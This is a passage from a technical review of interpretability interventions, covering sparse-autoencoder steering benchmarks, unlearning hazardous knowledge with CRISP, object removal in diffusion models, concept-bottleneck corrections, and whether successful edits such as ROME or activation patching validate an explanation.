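| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

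Prompting scored highest, and its lead was larger on the larger model. The autoencoders' steering score averaged 0.165 over all four layers. A text scores zero if any of its three ratings is zero, and the lowest score above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1. At least 83% of the autoencoders' texts must therefore have scored zero. Difference vectors did better, but at least three quarters of their texts must also have scored zero.

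Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. As with the image classifiers, a direction that separated two sets of activations well was a poor direction for steering. Difference vectors, another name for pattern-CAVs, again did better.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing latents by how well they detected each concept in 144 labelled training examples. This raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The higher score was just slightly above the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words.

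ReFT-r1 is evidence that steering with a single direction can work fairly well. It learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, and trains it both to detect the concept and to make the model write suitable responses. On the 2B model, it performed nearly as well as LoRA. Autoencoders therefore probably score low because their directions were not trained for steering and their labels are often poor, rather than because they steer with directions.

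Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the labels describe particular tokens rather than broader ideas. For the 2B model, they also had to use autoencoders trained on the version without instruction tuning. This mismatch can't be the main explanation for the low scores, because scores on the 9B model were no better.

### Choosing better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench by labelling latents differently. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the tags that best matched these predictions.

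The matching score is a version of F1, adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable. It penalizes false positives heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false positive lowers the score about ten times as much as a false negative. The procedure discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seem to have little effect on the output, then keeps the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

With these labels, autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B did about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.59 on that model. Prompting still did better. Wu and colleagues had reported a much lower score, 0.17, for autoencoders on the same model, but the two studies measured different things. AxBench sampled latents without regard to how well they steer, so its score is an estimate of what someone can expect from a typical labelled latent. Jørgensen and Hansen chose their 50 pairs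 from an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, so they estimated what the best-matched latents can do.

Jørgensen and Hansen compared the latents chosen by their procedure with random ones, keeping the original published labels for both. Steering worked better with the chosen latents, so some of the improvement comes from picking latents that are easier to steer with rather than from the new labels.

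The new labels also made the task easier. Prompting scored higher with them too, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to follow than many of the published ones, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". LoRA might also have improved, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench and did not train it on the new labels. They therefore compared the two methods on different concepts when they claimed that autoencoders perform on par with LoRA.

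A third possible difference is how the researchers set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned it separately for each pair. According to the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues also tuned it separately for each method and concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe them as using one value for all latents. Wu and colleagues chose among 14 settings using five instructions per concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose among 20 using 15 texts at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore had a better chance of finding a good strength.

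Tuning and clamping probably explain little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also evaluated 100 random latents with their published labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's low scores. This suggests that those scores are accurate for typical latents and that the improvement comes mainly from careful selection.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the method's settings on seven forums at one layer, and it also worked at a second layer they had not used for tuning. It may not transfer easily to other models, since they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the autoencoders available for it.

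These details hardly matter to someone who wants text about baseball, because prompting is easier and works better. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison is fair if the goal is control, because people who use the model can prompt it. If the goal is to check a latent's label, steering with the latent only has to produce the labelled concept more often than it would if the label were wrong, even if prompting works better.

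The gap between autoencoders and simpler vectors also depends on the task. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) steered models towards refusing harmful requests. It compared standard autoencoders with a new type whose latents can be negative, so that one latent can represent both "male" and "female". At one layer of Qwen3 4B, steering raised the model's safety score from 17.0 to 79.1 with a standard autoencoder, 81.3 with the new type and 80.6 with a difference vector. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.3 to 75.0, 75.9 and 75.8 respectively. The three methods' results were much closer than in AxBench, but the study did not compare them with prompting. MMLU also doesn't test whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

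### Removing knowledge from a language model

Prompting is a weaker alternative to concept-based methods when the goal is to remove knowledge, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete a prompt that tells it not to discuss dangerous viruses. They can also switch off a clamp. *Unlearning* means trying to remove the knowledge from the model itself. A concept-based explanation passes this test if someone can use it to remove one kind of knowledge without damaging the rest.

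*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder to identify what to remove from a language model. It compares two collections of texts, such as specialist virology and general biology, and selects latents that are active more often on the first and whose total activation is also much higher there. It then fine-tunes the model so that these latents have low activation on virology texts while activations on general biology texts stay close to the original. The change is in the model's weights, so it remains without the autoencoder.

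The evaluation has to reward forgetting and also penalise damage. It combines five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Overall} = \text{HM}(100 - U,\; R,\; M,\; 50F,\; 50C)$$

HM is the harmonic mean. $U$ is accuracy on questions about the hazardous subject, $R$ is accuracy on harmless questions from the same field, and $M$ is the MMLU score. $F$ and $C$ are a language model's ratings from 0 to 2 for fluency and for staying on the concept, as in AxBench.

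Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with two methods that don't use concepts. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous texts towards a random direction. ELM trains the model to treat the hazardous subject like a harmless alternative. They tried 200 combinations of settings for each method, and the table gives overall scores for the combination that did best on validation data.

| Subject and model | Unedited | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
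|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Biosecurity, Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 22.1 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 61.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 2 2B | 52.6 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

CRISP outperformed both methods it was compared with in every comparison, one of the better results for a concept-based method against alternatives that don't use explanations. It reduced Llama's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on harmless biology questions fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%.

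Yet CRISP's overall score is just 3.5 points higher than the unedited model's, mostly because fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77. Without that term, the harmonic mean would rise from about 55 to 70. How large an improvement CRISP appears to be therefore depends on how much weight we give to a language model's fluency ratings.

On cybersecurity with Gemma, the unedited model scored higher than the one edited with CRISP. The unedited model answered only 33.9% of the hazardous questions correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove, and any damage to fluency outweighed the benefit. The score also keeps rising as accuracy falls below chance (25%), although a model that does much worse than chance must still contain some information about the answers.

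CRISP's success is little evidence that the latents' names are accurate, because the procedure never uses them. Of the latents it selected in Gemma, one had a published label about flowers and another a label about a financial crisis. The first also responded to texts about viral replication, and the second to texts about poisoning and terrorism. Someone choosing latents by their labels would probably not have selected either.

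### Removing objects from images

A further problem with image generators is that a method can remove an object by ruining the picture. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. To stop it from drawing horses, researchers can find the latents that respond to horses and multiply them by a negative number at each step. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, examined what this does to the images.

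The researchers used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, whose prompts cover 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. A classifier checks whether the unwanted object is gone and whether the model can still draw other objects and styles. A grey smear in place of a horse passes the first check because the classifier doesn't detect a horse. The researchers therefore used a second model to look for visible artefacts, such as large blobs that don't fit the rest of the picture. It detected artefacts in about half of the steered images, compared with 2% of images from the unedited model.

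They then tried using the autoencoder only to locate the horse. Their method, *patch embedding replacement*, divides the image's activations into patches and marks those where the horse latents are active. It replaces the activations in the marked patches with activations from unmarked patches of the same image, so the later layers receive only values that the model itself produced. The table compares the two uses for each of three autoencoders, in percent.

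| Autoencoder | Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Steering | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | Steering | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | Steering | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE | Replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 22.5 |

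Replacement left far fewer artefacts than steering and usually removed objects about as well. With SAEmnesia, steering removed a larger share of objects, but half of its images had visible damage. On another diffusion model, SDXL Turbo, steering removed the object from only 14% of images and left artefacts in 61%.

The same latents worked well for locating horses but poorly for removing them. Cassano and colleagues attribute the damage to activations far outside the range that the model normally produces. Even at the median strength, steering with SAEmnesia pushed 28% of individual values out of that range. R-ClArC also separates locating a concept from removing it.

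The detector misses some of the patches that need replacing. Replacing only the patches that SAeUron's latents marked removed the object from 49% of images, and including the neighbouring patches raised this to 85%. Changing the prompt can also bring the object back. With SAEmnesia, adding a few specially chosen tokens reduced successful removal from 91% to 56% for replacement, and from 98% to 58% for steering.

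Simple fine-tuning is again competitive. SalUn, which changes selected weights of the model and uses no autoencoder, averaged 94.3% over the first three measures, compared with at most 91.5% for steering and 95.3% for replacement with G-SAE.

### How much error a model judge adds

Most of these results depend on using a model to evaluate text or images. Cassano and colleagues checked theirs by asking 18 people to look for artefacts in 150 images.

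| Images | People: artefacts | Model judge: artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| SAEmnesia, steering | 90.7% | 39.5% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 10.0% | 14.0% |

The judge ranked the three sets correctly but greatly understated the differences. We can estimate its errors by treating the people's verdicts as correct. If a share $p$ of images has artefacts, and the judge reports a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones, it will report

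$$p_{\text{judge}} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

The unedited images give $f = 0.10$. The steered images give $0.395 = 0.907s + 0.0093$, so $s \approx 0.43$, which means the judge missed more than half of the damaged images. With these two rates, the formula predicts 13% for replacement, close to the judge's reported 14%.

Errors like these shrink the gap between methods without changing their order, as long as they are the same for every method. A judge that scores one method's texts more harshly than another's is a more serious risk. AxBench would be sensitive to this because a mistaken zero for the concept makes the overall score zero.

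Jørgensen and Hansen found several such mistakes. Steering towards ornithology produced a biography of Walt Disney that described him as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this text a 0 for the concept, and gave another 0 to a text steered towards Spain that contained a comment in Spanish.

The judge can also rate outputs too highly. One prompt asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. Steering towards dinosaurs made the model suggest names such as "Jurassic Jigs" for "your dinosaur-themed YouTube channel". The judge gave this the top rating for following the instruction and an overall score of 1.5.

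For judge bias alone to explain why autoencoders scored 0.165 on AxBench when their true average was 0.239, the same as difference vectors, the judge would have to wrongly give zero to 31% of successful autoencoder texts and to none from difference vectors. That rate is high, but perhaps not impossible if latents tend to produce related ideas instead of the exact concept in the label. Explaining prompting's lead over autoencoders in the same way would require a rate of 82%, which is hard to believe.

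AxBench's detection task also provides some direct evidence that the judge is reliable. The task's prompting entry comes from the same judge rating whether a concept is present in labelled texts, and its AUROC is 0.929. But most of those texts are fluent, and the judge may be less reliable on the half-broken sentences that strong steering produces.

Other checks of the judge gave mixed results. Bhalla and colleagues had people rate 100 outputs from each of their four language models. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's coherence ratings was 0.94 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.71 for GPT-2 small. The $r^2$ values in the same table are not the squares of these correlations, so it is unclear exactly what some of the figures measure. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial in which students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured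 one steering method, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

Selecting the steering strength adds to the problem. AxBench and the later study both chose the strength that the judge rated highest, then used the same judge to score the result on other texts. Using other texts protects against lucky ratings, but not against the judge's consistent preferences. If the judge tends to overlook a method's subtler successes, the selection will favour strengths that make the concept more obvious but damage the text more. A second judge, or people rating a sample from every method, would be a better check on the final scores.

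## Correcting concept predictions in bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from concept scores, so a user can intervene by overwriting those scores, without a steering vector. Suppose the model labels a black wing as brown and predicts the wrong species. When an expert corrects the colour, the model recomputes the species, and its prediction should improve. If it doesn't, the model may not be using wing colour the way a birdwatcher would.

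Experts rarely take part in these experiments. Researchers simulate them by copying the right values from the dataset's annotations, which assumes that a real expert would never make a mistake.

### The correction curve

Researchers usually plot the model's error against the number of concepts corrected. *Concept Bottleneck Models* does this for a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Correcting two of the concepts lowered the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

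The curve depends on how researchers train the two halves of the model. They can train the label predictor separately on true concept values, or train both halves together, which lets the concept scores change in whatever way improves label prediction. On bird photographs, the error before any correction was 19.9% with joint training and 24.0% with separate training. But corrections helped the separately trained model more, because its label predictor had learned from the kind of values that an expert enters. One joint model for knee X-rays, trained with little weight on concept accuracy, did slightly worse when it received the true values.

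The order in which the expert corrects concepts also matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared several orders in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. A simple one starts with the most uncertain predictions, scoring each concept as $1/|\hat{c}_i - 0.5|$. A prediction of 0.55 scores 20 and a prediction of 0.95 scores about 2, so the expert would check the concept predicted at 0.55 before the other. Halving the error on birds took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty.

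The advantage of choosing by uncertainty shrinks when an expert corrects a whole group of concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error then required correcting 11 of the 28 groups in random order, or 7 in order of uncertainty. Correcting by group is probably closer to real use, since someone who can see that a wing is black also knows that it isn't brown or red.

Correcting every concept reduces the error on birds to zero, partly because the full set of concept values identifies the species. The original annotations are noisy, so researchers usually give every photograph of a species the values that most photographs of it have. On SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease photographs, Shin and colleagues found that about 29% of answers were still wrong with every concept corrected.

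The same preparation can make an accurate correction harmful. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but a few have white ones. After majority voting, the model may classify these few correctly only if it predicts "black", so an expert who correctly enters "white" could cause a mistake. Another convention sets a concept to zero when the relevant part of the bird is hidden. In a test on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, this convention raised the error to more than seven times its original level.

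### Why a right correction can worsen the answer

Even with accurate annotations, corrections can do harm if the concept scores contain *leakage*, which is information beyond the concept itself. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the label as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the model's score for concept $i$ reveals more about the label $Y$ than the concept's true value does.

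Suppose two species both have a hooked beak. A jointly trained model gives "hooked beak" a score of about 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks accurate, but the label predictor has learned to predict A above 0.75 and B below it. For a blurred photograph of species B, the score is 0.4, so the model gets the concept wrong but still predicts the right species. When an expert corrects the score to 1, the model wrongly predicts A.

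Correlated concepts cause a different problem, because the model can predict one from the other and then get both wrong together. Suppose it predicts "yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" from the same patch of colour. The label predictor answers A when this sum is positive and B otherwise:

$$1 \times \text{hooked beak} + 2 \times \text{yellow belly} - 2 \times \text{yellow underparts}$$

A bird of species A has all three features, so the sum should be $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$. In a badly lit photograph, the model misses both yellow concepts, but the sum is still 1 because the two errors cancel. If an expert corrects only the underparts, the sum becomes $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$ and the answer changes to B. Correcting the belly as well restores the right answer, so a test that corrects every concept at once would not reveal this fault.

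"Yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" are among the most strongly correlated pairs in the standard bird dataset, CUB. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher examined such pairs in CUB and in a collection of German traffic signs, where an octagonal shape always comes with the word "stop". They compared a model's accuracy on images with both concepts or neither to its accuracy on images with only one. For birds, the more strongly two concepts were correlated, the worse the model did on images with only one of them. When they erased a bird's bill from a photograph, the model still confidently predicted concepts describing the bill.

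The traffic signs gave weaker evidence, since only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images for the comparison. For the digits 1 and 2, erasing the 2 from a sign changed the predictions for both digits, while erasing the 1 changed almost nothing. A cleaner test with artificial images of 3D shapes showed that when two shapes always appeared together in training, a model could learn one and ignore the other. One model recognised rings with 99.5% accuracy but many-sided balls with only 43.1% on test images where the shapes were uncorrelated.

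Giving more weight to training images with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on the many-sided balls from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. Heidemann and colleagues trained only the part of the model that predicts concepts, so they did not measure how correlation affects corrections.

Removing all leakage may not be the best solution. If a list of animal concepts lacks "scales", a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the list is incomplete, and that it can be harmless if training also rewards right answers after all concepts have been corrected. One design gives the label predictor a side channel, an extra set of numbers that carry information the named concepts leave out. But if the label predictor learns to combine the side channel with the model's usual mistakes, correcting a concept while the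 side channel stays fixed can produce a combination that never occurred in training.

### Making corrections work in ordinary networks

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) extended corrections to networks without a bottleneck. The method needs a small set of examples with concept labels and has three steps.

1. **Train a probe.** A classifier $q$ learns to predict the concepts from the activation $a$ of one layer.
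2. **Edit the activation.** The method looks for the smallest change that makes the probe agree with the corrected concepts $c'$:
$$a' = \arg\min_{\tilde{a}} \; \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(q(\tilde{a}),\, c'\big) + \|\tilde{a} - a\|$$
A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement and less on staying close to the original.
3. **Recompute the label.** The later layers run on $a'$.

With a linear probe and a single concept, the smallest change is along the probe's weight vector. The edit is therefore much like P-ClArC with a filter, except that it can add a concept as well as remove one. Like the filter, it tends to point in the wrong direction for a correction.

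*Intervenability* is the expected fall in loss after a correction. For a bottleneck model with label predictor $g$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(g(\hat{c}),\, y) - \ell(g(c'),\, y)\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the label and the average runs over examples and over choices of which concepts to correct. If the average loss is 0.9 before correction and 0.6 after it, intervenability is 0.3. For an ordinary network, $g$ stands for the later layers, and $a$ and $a'$ take the place of $\hat{c}$ and $c'$. Because the measure is differentiable, Laguna and colleagues could also fine-tune the later layers to increase it.

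On photographs of animals, corrections improved even networks without this fine-tuning, and fine-tuned networks did better than a concept bottleneck model. On artificial data with some relevant concepts missing from the list, ordinary networks did better than the bottleneck model, and fine-tuning made corrections more effective while preserving that advantage. But corrections worsened the performance of a bottleneck added to an already trained network.

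Chest X-rays were a harder case, in which the networks had to decide whether a radiograph showed any abnormality and the concepts were specific findings such as a fracture. Corrections did not help without fine-tuning, but with it they worked better than in the bottleneck model. Even before correction, the fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

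This test makes corrections look more useful than they would be in a clinic. A doctor who tells the network that there is a fracture already knows that the radiograph is abnormal. The test also makes the original network's failure more striking, because the corrected concepts nearly gave it the answer.

### Whether less harm means better corrections

Average curves can hide harmful steps. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as $R_S - R_\varnothing$, the average loss after the correction minus the average loss before any correction. Partial harm is the harm of correcting some concepts but not all. They tested for partial harm on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, using models with a side channel. Even after training that rewarded right answers with all concepts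 corrected, 91.2% of the sampled correction orders included a step where the average loss was higher than with no correction.

They then added a penalty for every training example on which one more correction raises the loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after correcting $S$, and $i$ is the next concept. The loss is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right class. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the largest partial harm fell on average from 0.0054 to 0.0004 nats. An increase of 0.0054 nats lowers $p$ by about half a percent, so most of the harmful orders did little harm.

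Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, asked whether a reduction like this means corrections have become more useful. They point out that harm can also fall because a model responds less to every correction or because its predictions were worse to begin with, and their audit tests for both possibilities.

To detect a weaker response, the audit separates harm from useful gain. For a single correction, let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in loss. Then

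$$H = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \Delta\ell)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, -\Delta\ell)\big]$$

and the loss after correction is the loss before it plus $H - G$. Suppose four corrections change the loss by $-0.6$, $-0.2$, $+0.1$ and $+0.3$. Harm is $0.4/4 = 0.1$ and useful gain is $0.8/4 = 0.2$. A model that reacted half as strongly might have a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.1. Its harm is lower, but corrections now reduce the loss by 0.05 on average instead of 0.1. Intervenability is $G - H$, so it would register this change.

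The audit compares losses before and after correction to detect whether a model started out worse. Suppose correction raises model A's loss from 0.80 to 0.81 and model B's from 0.75 to 0.77. A has less harm (0.01 against 0.02), but its predictions are worse than B's both before and after correction. Intervenability can also miss a worse start, because a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve.

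The audit also includes a baseline that needs no new training method. It takes an ordinary model and multiplies the change that a correction makes to its class scores by a constant. The constant is chosen so that the baseline's harm on separate data matches that of the model under test. If the baseline does as well as that model, a weaker response to corrections is enough to explain the result.

#### Breast ultrasound

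Lai and colleagues applied the audit to three collections of breast-ultrasound images. The models predicted six descriptions that radiologists use, such as the shape and margin of a lesion, and then whether the lesion was malignant. One training method minimised the average loss over the possible partial corrections for each image, and the other minimised the worst loss. They trained models on all seven combinations of the collections and tested each on all three, for 21 comparisons. To isolate the response to corrections, they started both models from the average-case model's predictions and added each model's own changes.

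Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but each time it reduced useful gain by more, so the loss after correction was higher. The table gives results in nats for the three comparisons in which training and test images came from the same collection.

| Collection | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Rise in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
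| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

In another test, the researchers selected models either by harm or by loss after correction. The models selected by harm turned fewer wrong diagnoses into right ones than those selected by loss, a difference of 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases.

The 21 comparisons share images and models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 21 separate studies would be. Before any correction, the worst-case models were slightly better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones on all three collections, so the comparisons don't show that worst-case training produces worse models overall. The starting point also matters, since one BUS-BRA comparison reversed when both models started from the worst-case model's predictions. On 146 held-back BUS-BRA cases, the loss again rose, by 0.0083, but the interval from −0.0014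 to 0.0206 includes zero.

The models also predicted concepts poorly. For every BUS-BRA description, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate. Worst-case training did more harm than good only where the models predicted concepts badly, so it might not do so in a better model.

#### Birds

For the bird test, Lai and colleagues rebuilt 80 concept sets using Verghese and colleagues' procedure and trained models with and without the penalty. The table shows the average change the penalty caused. For the new results, the researchers first adjusted each model's overall confidence using validation images.

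| Measure | Verghese and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correction orders with a harmful state | −39.9 points | −39.5 points |
| Largest partial harm | −0.0050 | −0.0039 |
| Accuracy before correction | −0.10 points | −0.06 points |
| Loss before correction | not reported | +0.0049 |
| Loss after partial correction | not reported | +0.0047 |
| Loss after full correction | not reported | +0.0054 |

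The original finding held up, with less harm in all 80 sets. But the loss was also higher in all 80, both before and after correction. Without the confidence adjustment, the largest partial harm fell by 0.0042, but only because the penalised models started with a higher loss. Their loss was 0.0111 higher than the other models' at the start and 0.0069 higher at the points where harm was largest, and $0.0069 - 0.0111 = -0.0042$.

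A separate experiment fixed the starting predictions and let the penalty change only the response to corrections. The penalised models kept 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the useful gain from correcting a single concept. When both kinds of model were rescaled to the same harm, their average harm, gain and loss were equal within a margin of 0.0005 nat. That margin is rather generous, at about a quarter of the remaining useful gain, but the measured differences at the main comparison point were all below 0.00004 nat. The penalty changed the direction in which corrections moved the class scores as well as the strength of the response, but the change in direction brought no benefit on average.

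Scaling also worked for the models trained in the usual way. Multiplying the unpenalised models' responses by about 0.13 gave them the same largest partial harm as the penalised models, with a lower loss before, during and after correction. However, average loss rose at some point in 61% of the scaled models' correction orders, compared with 45% for the penalised models.

A likely reason for the lost gain is that the penalty rises for each example that gets worse but does not fall for those that improve. If correcting "black wing" improves the predictions for 90 birds and worsens them for 10, training can reduce the penalty by making the model less sensitive to wing colour, which also reduces the improvement for the other 90.

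The penalty raises the loss after partial correction only slightly in absolute terms, and a weaker penalty may not raise it at all. At 3% of the original strength, the penalty achieved 28% of the original reduction in harm without raising this loss.

### What corrections can test

In a strict bottleneck, the label depends on the image only through the concept scores, so overwriting a score changes an input to the label predictor. If the loss falls steadily with each correction, that is good evidence that the label predictor combines the concepts sensibly. It is not evidence that the concept predictor uses the right part of the image, because a model that predicts the bill from the plumage could still respond well to a corrected bill score.

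A side channel weakens the evidence because it lets the model reach its answer without the concepts. Entering wrong concept values on purpose is a useful check, since this should worsen a model's performance if it relies on its concepts and barely change it if the model bypasses them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared models by how well the evidence for each concept was concentrated in the part of the network assigned to it. Models that scored better on this measure improved more when given correct values and got worse by more when given wrong ones.

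Correcting an explanation that was added after training doesn't change the model's prediction. A probe, for example, reads a concept from the activations, but the later layers never use the probe's output. For the correction to have an effect, someone has to turn it into an edit of the activations, which adds new ways to fail. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, probes on an ordinary bird classifier were also less accurate, getting 9.3% of concepts wrong compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

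The chest X-ray result is therefore hard to interpret. Corrections may have failed because the original network didn't use the findings, because the probe misread them, or because the edit moved the activations in the wrong direction. Corrections worked after fine-tuning, but by then the later layers had learned to respond to the edits, so this success is little evidence of how the original network reached its answers.

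## What success on a task shows about the explanation

A successful intervention can be as hard to interpret as the failed corrections on the chest X-rays. If a false explanation would have worked as well, a successful repair is weak evidence that the explanation behind it was true.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

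Suppose an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and repairs based on true explanations succeed 90% of the time. If repairs based on false explanations succeed 10% of the time, a success raises the probability that the explanation is true from 50% to 90%. If they succeed 80% of the time, a success raises it only to 53%.

Suppose someone explains a classifier by saying that it relies on a watermark, which it represents along direction $v$ in layer 12. They are claiming that $v$ stands for the watermark, that layer 12 is where the network represents it, and that the network normally uses it. A repair based on this explanation can work even if one of these claims is false.

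### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

Researchers often check a claim about where a network stores something by changing it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this practice on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which has three steps:

1. The model completes a prompt about, for example, which city the Space Needle is in. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
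2. The researchers add noise to the vectors that represent "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. They copy the original activations back in at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

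If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.5, their tracing effect would be $0.499/0.922 \approx 0.54$.

The researchers then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer, to make the model give a new, false answer. ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J, a choice based on causal tracing averaged over many facts. At that layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), though it should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

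These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at nearly every layer tested. The average edit achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Edit success therefore varied little between facts edited at the same layer, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

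They suggest that each layer adds some information, and that an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore little evidence that the model stored the fact there, since the same edit would probably have worked at layer 21. Tracing could still be correct, because the place where a model carries a fact may not be the best place to change it. The experiments used short factual prompts and models with at most six billion parameters, so the results could differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

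### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way in which an intervention could succeed in the wrong place. They studied *activation patching*, which runs a model on input B while copying part of its activation from input A. To copy only the reading along a direction $v$ of length 1, the activation becomes

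$$a'_B = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

If the output changes as though the model had seen A, a natural conclusion is that $v$ represents whatever differs between the two inputs.

A tiny network shows why this can be wrong. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

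Suppose we now patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no component along the third value. The readings differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had copied the third value. But here the output changes because the difference between the inputs' first values makes the second value nonzero.

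Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that, to do this, certain attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. The neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

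Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction among those neurons so that patching it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would change the model's choice of name. They also trained one in the *residual stream*, the running total of all the layers' outputs. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the log-odds favor the wrong name on average.

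| Where they patched | Whole activation | Trained direction | Trained direction, without the part that later layers ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
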